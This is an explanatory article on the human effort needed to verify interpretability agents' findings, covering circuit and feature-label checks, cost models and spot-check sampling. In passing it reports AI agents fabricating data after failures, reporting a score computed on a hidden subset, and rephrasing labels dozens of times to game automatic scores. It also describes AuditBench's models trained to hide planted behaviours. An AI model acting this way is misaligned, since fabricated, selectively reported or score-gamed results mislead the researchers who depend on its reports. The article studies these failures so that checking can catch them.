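# Human effort needed to verify findings reported by interpretability agents

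## What interpretability agents report and what it means to verify it

Interpretability agents are AI systems that choose and run their own experiments on a neural network, then report conclusions about how the network works. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal computations. Researchers did this work by hand for years, often neuron by neuron, and it was slow. Agents can now do much of the experimenting, but some of what they report is wrong, so anyone who wants to rely on a report has to check it. Checking could take little human effort compared with the effort the agent saves, or it could use up most of that saving. This depends a good deal on what the agent reported and how thoroughly the reader wants to check it.

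### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations, which it updates layer by layer to predict the next token. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that responds to some pattern, such as text in Portuguese. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated.

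To separate such concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. It converts an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f

where d_f is the direction that belongs to feature f and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term measures the error of the rebuilt vector, the second measures the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, worked with SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT model that hold 131,072 features for a single layer. These features come out of training as numbers without names, so somebody still has to discover which one, if any, responds to Portuguese.

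A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one task. The standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this. It identified 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another, and sorted them into seven groups. Three of these groups carry out the main steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to John. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

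An attention head may attend to "Mary" without affecting the model's answer. To test whether the answer depends on the head, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change the model's internal activity and measure the effect on its output. In *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent system studied how models handle other people's mistaken beliefs. If a prompt mentions that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer a question about James's belief with "Los Angeles", wherever the final actually is. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, setting the output of one attention head to zero cut accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. Without that second measurement, the drop in accuracy could mean that the intervention had damaged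 the whole model.

### From a single label to an experimental loop

The older way to automate interpretability uses a language model once per feature. A program collects the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and the language model reads them and writes a short description. An interpretability agent works in a loop. It observes measurements, forms hypotheses, runs experiments that could distinguish between them, revises the hypotheses, and eventually reports its findings. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes an early agent from MIT that tests an artificial neuron with words such as "tree", "happiness" and "car". If the neuron responds most to "car", the agent might try planes and boats next, and conclude that the neuron responds to road transport but not to air or sea travel.

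In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent for analysing circuits on top of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent starts from measurements on ten prompts. In every round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses about what a component does, and requests further experiments, giving a reason for each. For example, to test whether one head in the Mary-and-John task responded only to acts of giving, it wrote the new prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, all of which can leave a record for a reviewer to go through.

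Extra rounds of testing can correct a bad first guess. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that tests each hypothesis about a feature by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not. One feature's single-pass label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but after testing, the agent settled on informal French phrasing.

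How often this happens is harder to say. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's underlying model, a revised label ranked first for about 79% of 300 features, but a random ranking could have put one first up to 80% of the time because as many as four revised labels competed against one original. The ranking also used the same seven metrics that guided the revisions, which further weakens the evidence. Haklay and colleagues found that their agent matched published explanations of six circuits about as well as a single pass did, so more experiments give a reviewer more to examine without necessarily producing a better answer.

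Agents that run experiments cost more than single-pass labelling. *AnyBottle* (2026) contrasts the two, and rates MAIA, an agent that experiments before it settles on a description, as impractical for an SAE with thousands of features but practical for a handful of concepts. A reviewer is therefore likely to receive either many labels with little evidence for each, or a few findings with long experimental records.

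### Three kinds of finding

A finding is one claim that an agent reports, together with the evidence it offers. The smallest kind is the feature label, a short description of what a feature responds to or what it causes. Those are separate claims, and *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that interprets features in both ways. A reviewer who tests only what activates a feature learns rather little about what it causes. Tan and colleagues had agents search for the SAE feature that matched a given concept. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 at picking features that separate, say, Portuguese text from English text about Portuguese, while the experts' choices scored 98.92. The researchers then added each chosen feature's direction to the activations to push the model's output towards the concept. On this test the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' choices scored 57.75.

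Circuit explanations are larger because they give each component a role and describe how the components work together. The explanation of the Mary-and-John circuit contains 26 heads, seven roles and a three-step procedure, and any one of these can be wrong while the rest are correct.

A report of hidden behaviour concerns a whole model and describes a tendency or goal that ordinary use does not reveal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models, each given one of 14 such behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained not to confess it. An investigator agent questions a model, in some runs with tools that read or alter its activations, and then makes ten predictions of what the behaviour might be. If the behaviour appears in conversation, a reviewer may be able to confirm the report by talking to the model, without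 explaining the mechanism.

### Levels of checking

A reviewer can check any of these findings more or less thoroughly. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a machine reviewer (an AI system that checks another agent's findings). The paper compares reviewing with and without access to the code, and gives examples of what each level of checking can catch.

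Reading the report takes the least effort and shows whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented. In one project, an agent concluded that its results strongly supported its explanation of the Mary-and-John task, although its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A careful reader who sees both statements can catch the mismatch, but can't tell from the report whether the numbers came from the experiment described, or from any experiment at all. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes agents that made up data when a bug or a blocked download stopped them from getting real results.

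Reading the code and logs shows what the agent set out to compute. In another of Bai and colleagues' cases, an agent studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation score of 0.66 for its circuit. Anyone who reads the code can see that it calculated the score on only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. But code that looks right can fail to run, and a reader cannot always be sure that the saved results came from the saved version of the code.

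Rerunning the agent's code exposes missing files, broken software environments and numbers that can't be reproduced, but it also repeats every mistake in the code. Rerunning the acronym project would most likely give 0.66 again, because it would use the same 20 examples.

Replication takes more work because the reviewer rebuilds the experiment from its plan without seeing the reported results. When Bai and colleagues' system did this for the acronym project, it followed the instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72. The difference from the reported result led to the discovery of the shortcut. The replication still supported the circuit, which scored slightly better than before, but it also showed that the agent had not measured what it had described. Replication can miss flaws in the plan itself, such as a missing control or a poor metric, because a faithful replication repeats them.

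The last level is to test the finding on new data or a new model. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, a smaller relative of Pythia-1B, as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 examples from a general text collection, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Testing only on the original task might have missed this. A circuit in GPT-2 small can be real even if no other model has it, so failure to find it in a new model limits how far the finding generalizes without making it false. A successful test supports the finding only for the inputs and models tested.

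The rejection rate, the share of checked findings that fail the check, may be low because the agent makes few errors or because the reviewer checked only the report. Two rejection rates are comparable only if the reviewers checked findings to the same depth.

### Why software tests have no full equivalent

Software developers rely on unit tests, small programs that compare a piece of code's output with an answer written down in advance. Goodfire's staff point out that research has "no such verifiable reward". A reviewer can still write a test to confirm that an intervention sets a head's output to zero, or that the right dataset loaded. But nobody can write down in advance what an unexplained head does, because the experiment was meant to find that out. Code can also run without errors while the conclusion is wrong. Goodfire's staff saw agents accept 100% accuracy that came from a bug, and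 present an F1 score of 0.5 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal".

Findings can also be partly true, which a pass-or-fail test handles badly. Barez and colleagues describe the two standard causal tests for a circuit. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour worse, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when activity from a different input replaces all activity outside it. They report that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, though no rule sets what percentage is enough.

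The Mary-and-John circuit shows how hard verification can be. In the 2022 study, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when an experimenter knocks out the name-mover heads, so removing a component can make it look less important than it is. They also wrote that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", but later researchers still use it as a reference case. The label of a single feature can also be hard to verify. For one feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent did not settle on either "coding snippets and equations" or terms from medical research, and it flagged the feature as having several meanings, which is information a reviewer would lose by marking either label simply right or wrong.

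Researchers who want known correct answers to check an agent against mostly have to create them. The MIT group built a benchmark of artificial functions with known behaviour, because real neurons don't come with correct descriptions. Sheshadri and colleagues know what their 56 models hide because they planted it. Others compare agents' findings with published human explanations, though these are imperfect, as the previous-token head suggests. Outside such benchmarks, the correct answer is usually unknown. In *AuditBench*, a run succeeds if any one of the agent's ten predictions matches the planted behaviour. Someone auditing a new model would also get ten predictions, but would have to work out which of them, if any, is true.

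## Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of doing the work by hand

An agent saves effort only if a person can check its finding in less time than they would have needed to produce it. Hand time is the number of human hours needed to produce a finding without an agent, and review time is the number needed to check it. Researchers have published very little about either. Most published hand times come from passing remarks people made about their own work, and are best read as rough estimates.

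### How long the work takes by hand

The best-known numbers are for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. The nodes are mostly features, and the edges show how strongly one feature affects another. To read a graph, a researcher works out what the important features respond to and groups related ones. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one group has features for Texas and another has features that promote the answer "Austin".

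Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, read many such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote that a trained person can pick out key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. They limited these estimates to cases where the method works, and they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a failed graph took as long to read as a successful one, each success would have required four to eight hours of reading, including the time spent on failures. The true figure depends on how early they gave up on the failures.

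Other published figures are similar, but they provide weaker support than they appear to. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words, but it comes from the same company and month as the one-to-two-hour figure. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives about two hours per prompt for an experienced person, quoting a podcast. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give one to two researcher-hours per graph, citing Lindsey and colleagues. Tan, Kabir and colleagues, in *Circuit Oracle*, write of hours of expert analysis.

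The most specific figure for a complete circuit analysis is roughly one researcher-day per circuit, from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and interpreted three circuits by hand. The researcher-day included removing unnecessary parts and testing their descriptions with causal interventions, so the figure covers some validation as well as the first explanation.

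These circuits were unusually easy, though. The researchers chose the three tasks for their apparent simplicity, and a program had already cut each model down to the parts that mattered. The circuit that determines whether a Python string closes with a single or double quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Across the researchers' tasks, circuits in ordinary models of similar ability were about 16 times as large. Haklay and colleagues say that circuit analysis in ordinary models has typically taken substantial time and several researchers. This suggests a good deal more than a day of work, but it is too vague to use in a calculation.

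The evidence is thinnest for feature labels. Nobody appears to have published how many minutes a person needs to label one feature. The nearest figure is a price for checking labels, from *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used paid raters to compare five methods of describing neurons in vision models.

Researchers had estimated that the human check would cost $108,000 and brought it down to $720, largely by choosing more carefully which images to show the raters. That choice alone cut the cost about thirtyfold. The price of a human check can therefore vary greatly with its design, but these figures don't measure how long a person takes to write a label.

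### What an agent costs to run

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran their feature-labelling agent on 26 features using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each feature, the agent made 13 calls to the model, used about 17,000 tokens, took just under three minutes and cost $0.006. A single-pass label took about seven seconds and cost $0.0002.

They also projected from published prices that a frontier model would cost under $0.13 per feature. This is probably too low, because the same method gives $0.002 for the small model, a third of the cost they measured. Scaling the measured cost by the ratio of the two models' prices gives about $0.41 per feature for the frontier model.

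Attribution graphs are also cheap to annotate by machine. Patel, Zhang and Hu had GPT-5 mini describe the features in each graph and sort them into groups, which cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the machine's groups scored at least as well as the human ones in automated tests of interpretability. But on arithmetic prompts, the machine's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

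*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks from 44 occupations, valued 404 minutes of expert work at $361, or about $54 an hour. At that rate, $0.41 pays for less than half a minute of an expert's time. A circuit study needs many more calls than a label does, but even at a hundred times the cost, about $41, it would cost less than an hour of expert time. The main cost of using an agent is therefore human time, so the calculations that follow leave out the machine's cost.

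### The break-even rule

Suppose that a finding takes h hours by hand. With an agent, a person spends a hours setting up the task and v hours checking the result. The check rejects a share e of the findings, and the person then redoes those by hand. The average human time per finding is

a + v + eh

and the agent saves time when this is less than h, which means when

a + v < (1 − e)h

Using an agent saves time only if the fraction of findings that pass is larger than the time for set-up and review divided by the time to do the work by hand. For example, if set-up and review together take a quarter as long as doing the work by hand, more than a quarter of the findings have to pass.

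Patwardhan and colleagues used almost the same formula, with the model's running time in place of the set-up time. On 220 tasks, experts reported an average of 404 minutes to do the work, and monitoring software logged an average of 109 minutes to assess a result, so review took 27% as long as the work. They counted a model's output as a success if a grader preferred it to the human expert's. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, below the threshold, and trying it first would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. o4-mini succeeded 29.1% of the time and just about broke even, at 1.02. GPT-5 reached 39% and a speed-up of 1.12, although it produced its output 90 times faster than a person. These speed-ups were calculated from average times, since nobody timed experts who worked this way.

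The result depends on how strict the reviewer is. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing outputs, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If reviewers had rejected only that 29%, the rejection rate would have been roughly 0.18 instead of 0.61, and the speed-up would have been about 2.2.

The rule also assumes that a rejected finding has to be redone from scratch, when sometimes a repair is enough. For example, the agent that scored its acronym circuit on only 20 examples just needed a new calculation on the full dataset. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reworks the GPT-5 figures to allow for repairs. The speed-up is 1.12 if fixing a failed output takes as long as redoing it completely, and 3.56 if fixing it takes no time. The upper figure is h/(a + v), the most that any agent, however good, can speed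 up the production of a finding if a person checks every one.

A team might also discard rejected findings and check others until one passes. This takes an average of (a + v)/(1 − e) hours per accepted finding, if each new finding has the same chance of passing. That is less than h under the same condition as before, so the break-even point doesn't change.

In a typical example of exploratory work, Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs by machine, had another model pick the ten most promising, read those ten, and found two interesting. If each graph took ten minutes to read, they would have spent 50 minutes reading per interesting graph. Counting the 1,000 to 2,000 hours that hand annotation would have taken as time saved would be misleading, because nobody would have annotated 1,000 graphs by hand to find two.

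### Two illustrative cases

The rule produces very different results for a feature label and a circuit study. The inputs below are assumptions, except for the 38% rejection rate, which was measured in a spot check of feature labels, and the 2.3 hours, which came from people who reviewed agents' experiments.

| | Feature label | Circuit study |
|---|---|---|
| Hand time, h | 10 minutes (assumed) | 40 hours (assumed) |
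| Set-up time, a | 0 (assumed) | 1 hour (assumed) |
| Review time, v | 5 minutes (assumed) | 2.3 hours (measured) |
| Rejection rate, e | 0.38 (measured) | 0.5 (assumed) |
| a + v | 5 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| (1 − e)h | 6.2 minutes | 20 hours |
| Average human time with the agent | 8.8 minutes | 23.3 hours |

For the label, using the agent saves 1.2 of the ten minutes the work takes by hand. This estimate counts set-up time as zero because one set-up can serve thousands of features. The saving is too small to trust because two of the inputs are guesses. If the check took two minutes, the agent would save 4.2 minutes per label, but if it took seven, using the agent would take longer than working by hand. If a reviewer could repair a bad label in three minutes instead of starting again, the agent would save almost four minutes even with a five-minute check.

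For the circuit study, the agent saves 16.7 of 40 hours. It would still save time if nine in ten findings failed the check. Most of the remaining 23.3 hours is spent redoing rejected studies and only 2.3 hours on review, so a more accurate agent would help much more than a faster check.

The large saving depends on the work taking 40 hours by hand. With the other inputs unchanged, the agent stops saving time once the hand time falls to 6.6 hours. Gao and colleagues spent a researcher-day on each of their simple circuits, which is only just above that. Lindsey and colleagues give one to two hours for reading an attribution graph, so a 2.3-hour review would take longer than the original reading.

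The depth of the check matters too. At a 50% rejection rate, a 40-hour study allows up to 19 hours of review, which would be enough for a reviewer to rebuild some of the experiments, but perhaps not all.

### When the check misses errors

The rule so far is accurate only if the check catches every error. If the check misses some, the agent looks better than it is, because the person redoes fewer findings and the formula includes no penalty for the missed errors.

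Suppose 38% of labels are wrong and the reviewer notices only half of the wrong ones. The rejection rate falls to 19%, and the average human time falls from 8.8 minutes to 6.9. The apparent saving grows from 1.2 minutes to 3.1, but 19 of every 100 labels are now wrong and in use.

Lijo proposes dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through, which gives the break-even time lost per error. Here that is 3.1/0.19, or about 16 minutes. If a wrong label later wastes more time than that, using the agent takes more time than it saves. In the circuit case, a reviewer who missed half of the errors would let through one wrong study in four, and the break-even time would be about 107 hours. A wrong explanation could waste that much time if several other researchers built on it.

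People also make errors when they do the work by hand, which these calculations ignore, so only the agent's extra errors should count against it. Lijo applies the method to a study of consultants who worked on a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Without the model, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With the model and some instruction in using it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The model was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

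Some evidence suggests that experts miss things when they check feature labels. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts diagnosed failures in automatic interpretation, sorting 88, 85 and 106 features into five categories. Their diagnoses scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against a reference set on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect. Choosing among five diagnoses is harder than accepting or rejecting a label, so these scores don't measure the share of errors a reviewer would catch, but they do make it optimistic to assume that reviewers catch every error.

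More time should catch more errors, but with diminishing returns. Lijo models a check as a search in which the chance of finding an error that is present is

s = 1 − exp(−v/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find it. A reviewer who spends κ minutes catches 63% of errors, and one who spends twice as long catches 86%. If finding a bad label takes five minutes on average, the five-minute check in the first case would miss more than a third of the bad labels.

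Reviewers who trust an agent too much may also stop early. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the correct error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. The experiment involved only one AI model, so people may behave differently, but it shows how a short review time can be a sign of poor checking.

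### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured both how long it takes people to produce interpretability findings by hand and how long it takes people to check an agent's version of the same findings. *GDPval* made a similar comparison for other professions, but experts reported their own times for doing the work, and the review times came from graders who were comparing pieces of work.

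Marin-Llobet and Ferrando make the most direct comparison within interpretability. They ran their agent on one of Gao and colleagues' models and reported that it cut the analysis from about one researcher-day to under two minutes. But the agent found only two of the four neurons that the researchers had identified in the model's first layer. It was searching for neurons that distinguish the two kinds of quotation mark, and one of those it missed responds to both. In their day of work, the researchers had also described how the parts of a circuit connect and tested that description, whereas the agent produced only a list of neurons. The two minutes also didn't include time for a person to check the list.

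Without paired timings, nobody knows how review time grows with the time needed to do the work by hand, and the contrast between the two cases depends largely on that relationship. The label case assumes that checking takes half as long as doing the work. In the circuit case it takes about 6% as long, but the 2.3 hours and the 40 hours come from different studies. If a proper check of a circuit also took half as long as the original work, set-up and review would take 21 hours against a limit of 20, and the agent would save no time. It is therefore reasonable to expect larger savings on long studies that are quick to check, but the evidence doesn't show how many long studies can be checked quickly.

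Asking researchers to estimate how much time an agent saves them wouldn't settle whether checking its findings takes less effort than doing the work by hand. Lijo points out that software developers in a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, misjudged their own speed-up from AI by about 40 percentage points. A better study would randomly assign similar findings to be worked out by hand or by an agent with human review, time both, and have someone who doesn't know which method was used check the results for errors.

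## Spot-checking feature labels

Automated interpretability produces more feature labels than any other kind of finding, too many for people to check them all. Checking the labels for all 131,072 features of a single Gemma-2-9B-IT SAE would take about 10,900 hours at five minutes each. In a spot check, a person checks a sample of the labels to estimate how often the labelling method goes wrong. This takes far less time, but it doesn't identify which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

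### How to check a label

The sample should be random, because labels picked out as interesting may be better or worse than the rest. It also helps to divide the features into types and sample from each (stratified sampling), because some types are harder to label. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who took part in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research, grouped features by the share of their total activation that came from a single token. A program can calculate this share for every feature. Where one token accounted for at least half of the activation, the best available label had an average automatic score of 91.6%. Where no token accounted for as much as a tenth, the average was 76.7%. A reviewer who samples equal numbers from each type must weight each type's failure rate by how common the type is, or rare types will count too much.

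For each label, the reviewer looks at texts that activate the feature weakly as well as strongly. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations often seem to follow one clean pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that looking at only the strongest activations measures just recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label. If a neuron responds to dogs but is labeled "animals", every image that strongly activates it fits the label, so the label looks perfect even though cats and horses don't activate the neuron.

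A reviewer can expose this kind of mistake by writing some texts that should activate the feature and some that should not, then running them through the model. Near misses are the most useful. For a feature about recorded evidence, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tried sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" alone would activate it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that near-miss sentences were better at proving them wrong.

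A reviewer can also test a label by using it to predict which texts activate the feature. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer* (2026), people read a label and two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature, and chose the one they thought did. With labels from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The researchers hid the name of the labelling method from participants, which is also worth doing in any spot check that compares an agent with something else.

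When a feature stays inactive on a text that fits its label, the problem may be the feature rather than the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write texts similar to those that activated a feature. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to respond to the new texts, which human raters confirmed were similar to the originals. On average, features in larger sparse autoencoders responded less reliably. No short label can fully describe a feature that responds to only some examples of a pattern, so a reviewer should record such cases separately from badly written labels.

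None of these tests shows what the feature does to the model's output. To find out, the reviewer steers the model by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model writes, and compares the result with normal output. Parkhamchuk and Payne got the best results at a strength of around 2 to 3 on their scale, and higher settings produced gibberish. Checking which next tokens the feature makes more likely also helps, and is quicker than steering.

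The reviewer then records the type of failure as well as the verdict, because a wordy label might need only a minute's editing, while a label that describes the wrong thing has to be replaced.

### How often one-shot labels fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne did this kind of check on Delphi, a widely used labelling library from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi labels each feature in a single pass, without running experiments. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* (2024) introduced the method and applied it on a very large scale.

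Parkhamchuk and Payne took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the labels. To pass, a label had to account for most of the feature's activations, hold up on edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the output, and fit in one or two short sentences.

Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed on at least one of these criteria. Seven had sensitivity problems, which usually means the label was too broad or too narrow. Another seven belonged to output-centred features, which are better explained by the next token they promote than by the text that activates them. For example, Feature 11 promotes a next token related to applications, but Delphi described patterns in the preceding text. Two labels were factually wrong. One described a feature that responded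 to tokens ending in "u" as detecting "short substrings". The remaining three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list of weekdays and time expressions for a feature the researchers could describe in 14 words.

The rejection rate depends heavily on this strict standard. Only two of the 50 labels (4%) were plainly false. Someone browsing features for ideas could accept a label that is slightly too broad, but someone who plans to steer a model needs to know how features affect the output, and would have to count all seven output-centred cases as failures.

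The study was also small. It tested the first 50 features, not a random sample, from one layer of one model, with labels from one labelling model. Feature numbering is arbitrary in most SAEs, so the lack of random sampling may not matter much, but a different SAE or a stronger labelling model could give a very different rate.

### Why careful human labels scored worst

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures. It could look at weak activations, write test sentences, steer the model and revise its label. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so running it on all of the roughly 16,000 features in an SAE of this size would cost about $6,000 to $27,000. They compared the agent with Delphi and with interpretability researchers who had similar tools, using the automatic scores that normally replace a human check.

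The detection score measures whether a language model can use the label to predict which texts activate the feature. In EleutherAI's design, the test includes activating texts from across the range of strengths, along with random texts that do not activate the feature. Fuzzing is similar but concerns individual tokens. The scoring model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A third score, embedding, measures how well the label matches activating texts in a search by similarity of meaning. The results for 27 features were:

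| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The human labels nearly matched Delphi's on embedding but scored lower on detection and fuzzing, where the scoring model has to apply the label as a rule. On Feature 1, for example, Delphi's label was simply the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The experts had added qualifications to account for weak activations, and Parkhamchuk and Payne think these confused the scoring model. On Feature 7, the human label scored below chance even though it had been accurate in manual tests.

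Scoring favoured wrong labels for output-centred features, which made up about 15% of those the researchers looked at. The human label for Feature 11 correctly described the kind of token the feature predicts, but that is little help in working out which texts activate it. The label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label, which described the wrong thing, scored 85.5%.

The agent learned to write labels that scored well. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature and then spent 45 attempts rephrasing the label, trying to raise its score by 2%. It rarely used steering, which did not improve its scores. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result scored higher than both Delphi and the agent, which suggests that scores can rise without anyone understanding the features better.

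Calling the human labels better is somewhat circular, because the experts wrote them to meet the same five criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne used to judge them. The sample of 27 features is also small, and a stronger scoring model might handle detailed labels better. But these objections can't easily account for Feature 11, where the label that scored higher misdescribed the feature.

Other studies give reasons not to accept a label on its score alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights and found that, in many settings, the labels scored about as well as labels for trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). The labels for the random models may well be accurate, since even a random network responds differently to different words, but they describe nothing the model has learned. *Building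 Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices about the labelling and scoring set-up account for most of the variation in scores, so a gap of a few points between two sets of labels may not reflect a difference in quality.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found a shortcut in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The activating examples were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so a rule that checked only whether the ninth token was marked could often give the right answer without using the label. Language models rarely followed this cue when it gave the wrong answer, but each model had only 16 such cases, so it is unclear whether this flaw in the test inflates real scores.

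Scoring models can be quite reliable. For *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model made the same yes-or-no judgements on 150 texts, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used a task in which raters spot the text that doesn't belong. Across 40 features, two people's results had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. This supports using language models for individual judgements, but a person still has to check that the test includes near misses and measures the feature's effect on the output, because a reliable judge can't make up for a test that leaves these out.

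### Whether refining a label helps

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did no better than Delphi overall, but *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on features that are difficult to interpret, after its agents had tested and revised their labels. The agents also explained some features that the researchers had found opaque, including one that responds to conceptual parallelism. The paper argues that some features may seem uninterpretable only because people expect to explain them in a single attempt.

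The two results may differ because Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't select their features for difficulty. But their agent also failed to beat Delphi on the five features with the most scattered activations, scoring 74.2% against 76.2%. The underlying model seems to matter too. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's experiments, a refined label ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet but only 64% with GPT-4o mini, although here too a random ranking could have given as much as 80%. These comparisons all use automatic measures, so they don't show whether a person would find the refined labels more accurate.

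A feature that makes no sense at first may therefore be worth sending back to an agent before a reviewer records it as uninterpretable. The final label may also not be the best one in the log. In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne saw their agent reach a correct label and then replace it with a worse one. But the runs were 60,000 to 350,000 tokens long, so a reviewer with five minutes could check only the main candidate labels.

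### How many labels to check

Parkhamchuk and Payne's 19 failures in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%, if the 50 features count as a random sample. That range is too wide to show whether labelling with an agent saves time. If a label takes ten minutes to write by hand and five to check, the agent saves time only if fewer than 50% of its labels are rejected, and 50% lies inside the interval.

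To estimate a failure rate e to within a margin d, a reviewer needs about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / d²

labels, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors for 95% confidence. With e = 0.38 and d = 0.05, this comes to 362 labels, or 30 hours at five minutes each. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The five minutes is again an assumption.

A reviewer who only wants to know whether labels are good enough can often stop sooner. If the true failure rate is e, the chance that n random labels all pass is (1 − e)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 labels, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 passes in a row support a failure rate below 5%, at 95% confidence.

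| Aim | Labels to check | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 38% to within 10 points | 91 | 7.6 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 362 | 30 |
| Estimate it to within 2.5 points | 1,448 | 121 |
| Support a rate below 5%, with no failures | 59 | 4.9 |
| Support a rate below 1%, with no failures | 299 | 25 |

Labels with a true failure rate of 2% would pass the test, which allows no failures, only about 30% of the time, so one failure in 59 is not a reason to reject the whole set. If the labels were as poor as Delphi's, a reviewer would expect to find the first failure by about the third label and could stop early.

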